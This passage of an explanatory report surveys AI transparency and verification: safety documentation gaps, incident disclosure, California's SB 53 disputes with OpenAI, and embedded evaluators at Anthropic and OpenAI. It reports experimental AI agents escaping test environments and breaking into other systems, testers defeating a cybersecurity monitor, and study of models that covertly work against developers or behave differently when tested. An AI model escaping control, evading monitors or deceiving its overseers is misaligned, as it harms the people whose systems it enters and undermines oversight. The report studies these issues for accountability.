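HubSpot's "AI Model Cards" page describes both its own models and those of other companies, which would help the auditor identify the model. The entry for the Prospecting Agent describes the agent's job and includes a diagram of how data flows through the model. For another feature, HubSpot lists security controls, including a commitment that no customer data will be used to train third-party models. HubSpot reports that a security firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results.

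Staufer and colleagues describe an agent of this kind as a joint product of the platform and the business. The business cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use of its templates. HubSpot therefore has a good reason not to vouch for each customer's configuration, but a weaker one for publishing no tests of its templates at their default settings, which it controls.

Other product makers refer readers to the model's developer. ServiceNow's *Third-Party Model Card* covers models ServiceNow offers on its platform but has not trained or modified. For GPT-5.2, it names Microsoft Azure as the provider and OpenAI's system card as the source. An auditor who follows the reference will learn about GPT-5.2, but not about the tools and permissions a ServiceNow customer has given it.

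OpenAI could answer most of the auditor's questions about ChatGPT Agent itself, because it supplies the model, the tools and the virtual computer on which the agent works. Its card for the agent covers risks such as hallucinations and attempts to bypass the safeguards. ChatGPT Agent is also the only one of the thirty that signs its web requests cryptographically, so a shop with a disputed order can check whether the request came from the agent. At least six of the other agents send requests that resemble those of a person using an ordinary browser.

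Nearly all the agents outside China depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Better documentation of those three families would therefore help auditors of many products, but the auditors would still need separate tests of each agent with its tools.

### How far to trust the counts

An empty field means the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have run thorough tests and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. The selection favours large companies and leaves out specialised agents and those that developers use only internally.

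The counts have changed as the researchers revised their entries. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. In the version of the paper presented in June, the figures were 227 and eight. Browser agents had the largest share of missing safety information in February, but enterprise agents had the largest share in June. The ranking of the two types is therefore less reliable than the overall finding that most safety fields are empty.

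The index describes the products as they were on 31 December 2025. No later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and its website still presents the 2025 edition. Developers have since replaced many of the models. For example, the Claude Code entry relies on tests of Opus 4.5, but Anthropic has now released Opus 5.5.

### Tracing an incident back to its data

Investigators need the same documents to trace a harm back to its cause. In 2023, for example, researchers found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then struggled to establish which other models had used the dataset, because developers documented their training data poorly.

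In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) tested how common this problem is. The researchers, mainly from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, took 135 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn from news reports. The incidents dated from January 2022 to March 2024, and their records mentioned data. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, including 23 that did not identify the system clearly enough, 54 systems remained.

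Worth and colleagues could not identify the underlying model for 29 of the 54 systems, so they could not look for its data. These 29 included all seven self-driving or driver-assistance systems and all five facial recognition systems. The other 25 were mostly chatbots and image generators, whose makers tend to publicise the names of their models. The researchers checked these 25 against ten indicators from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, such as the size and sources of the data. On average the systems met two indicators, and nine met none. An outsider could therefore find at least one of the ten facts for only 16 of the 54 systems, or 30%.

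A single researcher did the sampling and scoring, and the team did not ask the companies for missing information, so it may have overlooked some documents. The indicators were also designed for foundation models and may suit a driver-assistance system less well. But the team could not identify 29 of the models, and that result does not depend on the indicators. An investigator who doesn't know which model a product uses cannot look up the model's data, which Worth and colleagues call a "hierarchy of transparency".

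Even full documentation of an agent's model and its data may not explain an incident, because the cause may be the order in which the agent used its tools. A participant in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build multi-agent systems, said that finding out why something happened requires an audit log of the agents' interactions. Such logs may contain customers' private data, so an investigator would normally have to ask the companies for them.

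### Incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and events in public filings, and can be liable for misleading statements. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether these filings give outsiders another way to learn about AI incidents. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the twelve months after each incident.

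| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about the technology or type of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

The second row is uncertain because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases. The researchers later moved one of them up to the first row. If the other two contained only general language, the total for the top two rows would be five instead of seven. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosures missed by their searches, but that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%.

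In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language matched either the technology or the harm, but not both. For instance, a filing might discuss the risks of chatbots without mentioning the kind of harm that a chatbot had caused.

The seven disclosed incidents mostly had large costs or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in the filings. An investor can learn an incident's cost from such a filing, but an auditor looking for the cause would also need technical records, such as the system's version and test results.

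Chincholikar and Chawla do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many incidents are too small to affect a large company's finances. The researchers did not search press releases or company websites, where some companies may have described an incident.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, a larger study from November 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues examined whether companies had at least warned of the right type of risk. They used AI models to sort incidents and filings into 24 risk types, and a human coder checked samples. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could compare, the company did not mention the risk type before the incident or in its next filing. That share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so general warnings have become much more common. But companies themselves reported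 only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

Companies that had provided the system involved in an incident had warned of that type of risk beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can leave out risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the model without telling the deployer.

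This method cannot cover most incidents. Of the 9,001 that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

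## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and system cards

In 2025, developers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models of their time, decided for themselves when to publish safety documents. Some published them late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later, saying that the first release was experimental. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

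California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The rule does not apply when a developer shares a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. A company might use that exception to defend a delay like Google's, but the argument would be weak for a model that anyone could use.

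### Who must publish what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. AI21 used about 0.6% of that amount to train its Jurassic-2 model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

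| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | The public, by the time of release |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework | Large frontier developers | The public, by the time of release |
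| The safety framework itself | Large frontier developers | The public, with a review at least once a year |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers | The state only, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The state, within 15 days |

The first two rows make up the transparency report, which a developer can include in a system card. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it sets risk thresholds, when it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify which tests a company should run, but a large developer must follow the framework it has published. It can change the framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

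The published risk assessments cover only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A developer would not have to report that its model was much less accurate for one racial group. SB 53 also does not require a description of the training data, which a separate California law covers.

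Outsiders may struggle to tell which models the law covers. Few developers disclose how much computing power they used for training, and the transparency report does not have to include that number. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and in doing so it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### Redactions, secrecy and penalties

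A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something was removed, and an investigator could later ask for the original.

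Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will publish only anonymised incident totals, starting in 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, a report is usually mandatory only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

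Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to follow their own frameworks, and making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

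An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, legislators responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. Of these changes, dropping the audits matters most for verification, because a developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved but can comply by reporting that there were none.

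### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as OpenAI's first with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, because the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

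A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, last revised in April 2025, lists capability levels, risks and required safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity capability, the framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

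The card gives some support to this claim. OpenAI writes that it monitors its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts.

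The framework's text favours the Midas Project, though not decisively. The condition "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column describing the risk but not in the column listing the safeguards. Still, the risk is the reason for the safeguards, so the condition could arguably apply to both. Under another table in the framework, OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities. This requirement appears in the row for long-range autonomy, so it could apply to every High model or only to autonomous ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.

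Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that he saw no ambiguity in the wording of OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This is a fair point, because OpenAI wrote the framework and only OpenAI could clarify it.

The outsiders needed only the framework and the system card to make their complaint, but they could not settle it. They did not know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model or what unpublished safeguards existed. OpenAI's exemption depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the outsiders could not measure in the way the framework requires. It seems OpenAI could not either. The company admits in the card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, such as a public test of computer tasks.

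The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. This leaves some doubt about whether breaking only the older one would violate the law.

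The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are in numbered tiers, with Tier 3 the highest. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for any major model released since then: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

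OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices match legal requirements.

For some risks, the two frameworks' definitions are so similar that readers can work out the missing tier from the older rating.

| Risk | Tiers in the new framework | Closest rating in the April 2025 framework |
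|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High resembles Tier 2; Critical has almost the same wording as Tier 3 |
| Weapons | Three | High and Critical for biology and chemistry closely match Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | None that matches; a rating for AI self-improvement covers part of the risk |

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, for example, which corresponds to Tier 3 if the definition has not changed. The missing tier for manipulation is also a weak complaint under SB 53, because OpenAI has not defined any tiers for manipulation and it is not one of the catastrophic risks in the law. The framework includes manipulation because OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy European rules as well.

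The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the dangers it covers, and OpenAI states in its new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they make under their frameworks, along with the results. If OpenAI assessed this risk, the summary should be public, and if it didn't, it seems to have departed from its framework.

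OpenAI still has possible defences. It promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promises to publish each one. It might also argue that material elsewhere in the cards amounts to an assessment of loss of control. The Midas Project could check the cards for tiers and risk categories, but it could not see whether OpenAI had assigned tiers internally.

### Long cards with gaps

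Astra's card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that summarises these documents. Reading it would take nearly two hours at 250 words a minute. The GPT-5.3-Codex card has roughly 10,000 words. The website covers 28 cards, 24 of them for models released in 2026, including seven from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. An outsider checking every card against its developer's framework therefore has a great deal to read, and a card's length is a poor guide to whether it contains a particular assessment.

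The GPT-5.3-Codex card nonetheless discloses weaknesses in the model's safeguards. OpenAI uses a second model to monitor conversations for dangerous cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged (recall), and only 37.1% of its flags were correct (precision).

Outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor. In one exercise, they submitted 21 general-purpose methods for bypassing it, six of which worked on all six sample prompts. In another, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop its own method.

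These results are useful to an auditor but do not strictly describe the released product. The testers in the two exercises used earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI changed the monitor's settings several times during that period. OpenAI says the newer model could change some results, but probably not by much. Unlike many developers, it published enough detail for readers to notice the difference in versions.

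The card has no section on training data and does not break down its safety results by group. OpenAI gave more of this information in its voluntary card for the child-safety classifier. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to describe catastrophic risks, but it lets them omit the ordinary facts that an auditor of a hiring or medical product would need.

### California's suit against OpenAI

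California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after experimental AI agents escaped from the company's test environments and broke into other computer systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told the public about only 27 incidents of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80.

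The two totals may also reflect different definitions of an incident. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), of stonewalling state investigations. No court has ruled on these claims. In August, OpenAI had published its own report on the events, in which it acknowledged that models had bypassed their isolation and said it was tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

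Xinhua describes two legal grounds for the suit, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can use it against misleading safety claims whether or not a framework covers them. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. It is also seeking court orders and any profits from the alleged violations.

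Even if the figures are right, OpenAI may not have broken SB 53 by leaving incidents out of its public documents. The law does not require developers to publish a list of incidents, and many escapes during tests would not meet its definition of a critical safety incident. The Midas Project's method of comparing a framework with a system card lets outsiders notice that a promised assessment is missing, but not that a list of 27 incidents should have had more than 80 entries. The higher number came from a state investigation in which Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI.

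### Companies that write their own rules

The case for SB 53's approach is that regulators do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

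Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services. Their argument is still reasonable, because a detailed list of tests written into law in 2025 would probably have been out of date by late 2026, whereas companies can revise their frameworks as models change.

One objection to SB 53 is that companies write the rules by which the state judges them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a company that promised almost nothing would be the safest from penalties. OpenAI got into difficulty over GPT-5.3-Codex because a table in its framework contained a definite requirement. Its newer framework has more phrases such as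 "where appropriate", which make a violation harder to prove.

The duty to publish offers some protection against this. Customers, journalists and rival developers can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publicly explain why. The Midas Project's complaints show that outsiders read these documents closely. But they can check only whether a company's documents are consistent with each other, not whether a test was sound or a safeguard works.

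The law therefore does more for trust than for verification. It protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities and makes companies keep unredacted records, which would both help an investigation. It does not require independent examination of a developer's tests, because legislators removed the audit requirement. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do so under agreements with the companies. Ziosi and co-authors accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents.

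California could restore the audits without choosing every test. An auditor could check whether the company had run the assessments it promised and whether the published summary matched the results. The state could also set a minimum for the framework, such as a published result for every risk the law names. Either change would have helped resolve the dispute over loss of control.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that more demanding rules would cost small developers most and protect established companies from competition. This is a real concern for rules about staff and monitoring technology, but less so for an audit requirement limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

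### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are counterparts to California's law. Ziosi et al. describe both states' frameworks as similar to California's and inspired by it.

New York's version is stricter in some respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 there was no record of how well it works.

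The state laws may also shape a federal one. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework based on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied California's law unchanged, developers across the country would have to publish and follow their own safety rules, but they would still choose those rules.

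## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI: private access, published findings

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let small groups of outside assessors work inside their companies, although SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. The assessors see confidential records and then publish their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the main reason for the arrangement, which is that the company will not publish safety information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that an outsider can review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. The public then gets an assessment other than the developer's own, while the material stays private.

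### Levels of access

An assessor with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. Some assessors get this access before release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. White-box access also lets the assessor examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research considers the evidence from white-box access stronger because it can show whether a model behaves well for the right reasons.

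Even a complete copy of a finished model does not show how the company's staff use it or what happened during training. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* gave three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the first two reasons are hard to dispute, since no test of a finished model can reveal a gap in the company's monitoring.

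### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's main embedded assessor is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether a passage falls within one.

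Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its first long assessment at Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to work without a fee. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

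### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records, talks with researchers |
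| Goodfire | Signs of problems inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI's tests may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | The internal tests themselves |

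In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run, but the agreement does not let it switch to another run that looks more worrying. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

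OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. It may redact the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its findings. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board can read the full reports. The committee could therefore notice a misleading redaction, although its members are responsible for OpenAI rather than for the assessor's readers.

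Apollo can publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no trace of it in the logs. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the engineer had said.

Assessors who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on its devices, which reduces the risk of leaks. The assessor METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. But assessors also need to keep their test questions private, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne,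 2025) points out. A developer that saw the questions could train a model on them, and an assessor who runs tests on the developer's machines may find it hard to rule this out.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who welcomes the programme, agrees that it does not meet the pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

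No findings under the November agreements seem to have appeared by early December 2026. If Apollo's team started when the pilot was announced, it will be there until March 2027. Earlier, in October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

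### Audit cards

Readers can't easily interpret an assessor's conclusion without knowing who the assessor was, what it could see and who paid for the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard list of this information, which an assessor can publish separately or include in an existing report. The list has six items, derived from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with ten experts. For all six, the report should also justify the assessor's choices and state its assumptions and limitations.

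The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025. They gave each report 2 points per item for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Item | What the report should cover | Reports with any information |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The assessors' expertise and background | 12 of 20 |
| What | The system, the aim of the test, and what would make the results out of date | 20 of 20 |
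| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 20 of 20 |
| Access and resources | What the assessors could see and use, and their time, funding and computing power | 7 of 20 |
| Integrity | The selection of the assessors and their pay | 3 of 20 |
| Review | Independent checks of the method, a way to submit corrections, and a summary for laypeople | 18 of 20 |

No report received full marks for access or integrity, and the average scores were 0.35 and 0.15 out of 2. The three reports with any information on integrity all came from developers. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside assessors (Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute), and all seven scored zero for integrity. Readers can guess who funds a government institute, but they cannot tell from these reports whether a private assessor received money from the company it assessed.

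Like those of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, these scores measure only disclosure, not the quality of the tests.

### The card applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the findings of its eleven-week assessment at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

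METR carried out the assessment over eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 27 person-weeks of work. The assessment covers Anthropic's rate of progress, not the safety of a particular model, and the estimate applies to the date in the title.

METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main estimate, based on a composite of many test results, was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also reported that other reasonable choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

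*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it question Anthropic researchers, but could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It had more access in one respect for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when participating companies let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

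METR disclosed that it took no payment, that it used free tokens, and that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This allowed more redaction than the predefined categories in Anthropic's October announcement, perhaps because the work had begun in August.

The assessment is weakest on outside review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so no outsider can fully repeat the analysis. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. METR warned that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

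METR's report includes the facts about access and payment that most earlier reports omitted. Readers can learn from an audit card that evidence is missing, but not whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

### What METR found in the private records

The best argument for private access comes from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above two plausible. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that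 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in question posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had been more critical in May. In its February report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was inadequate evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

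These reviews show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. They are weaker evidence of how the arrangement would work under pressure, because METR agreed both times that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would drop its assessors or redact more heavily if the assessors concluded that an important model was too dangerous to use.

### Accountants and bank examiners

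Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if, for example, they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

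The comparison with accountants also partly supports private access. Financial auditors read confidential records, publish little more than an opinion, and are paid by the companies they audit. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so it is more independent in that respect. But investors don't have to rely on an auditor's character alone, because the law requires companies listed in the United States to be audited and sets rules on auditors' independence, and a regulator can inspect the auditor's files. Nobody has an equivalent right to inspect METR's evidence.

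Anthropic prefers to compare its assessors with bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, cited that precedent when he promised the access in September. The two are alike mainly in working on site. Examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't send them away or refuse them records, whereas METR needs Anthropic's consent to stay and to see records. However, METR tells the public more, since examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

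Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Guaranteed access would do the most to answer Gyges, because a company could no longer remove an assessor whose findings it disliked. Governments could also give a regulator the right to read the unredacted reports and judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weak argument, which Anthropic now decides for its own documents.

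## The EU AI Act: what the public sees and what only authorities see

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority a right of access that companies cannot withdraw. METR has no such right at Anthropic. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the developers of large models and to test the models itself. The public has a right to much less, which for a large model is mainly a summary of the training data.

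### Who can read which document

The Act sets documentation duties for general-purpose AI models, which are roughly the same as foundation models, and for high-risk systems. High-risk systems serve certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or act as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Document | What it covers | Who can read it |
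|---|---|---|
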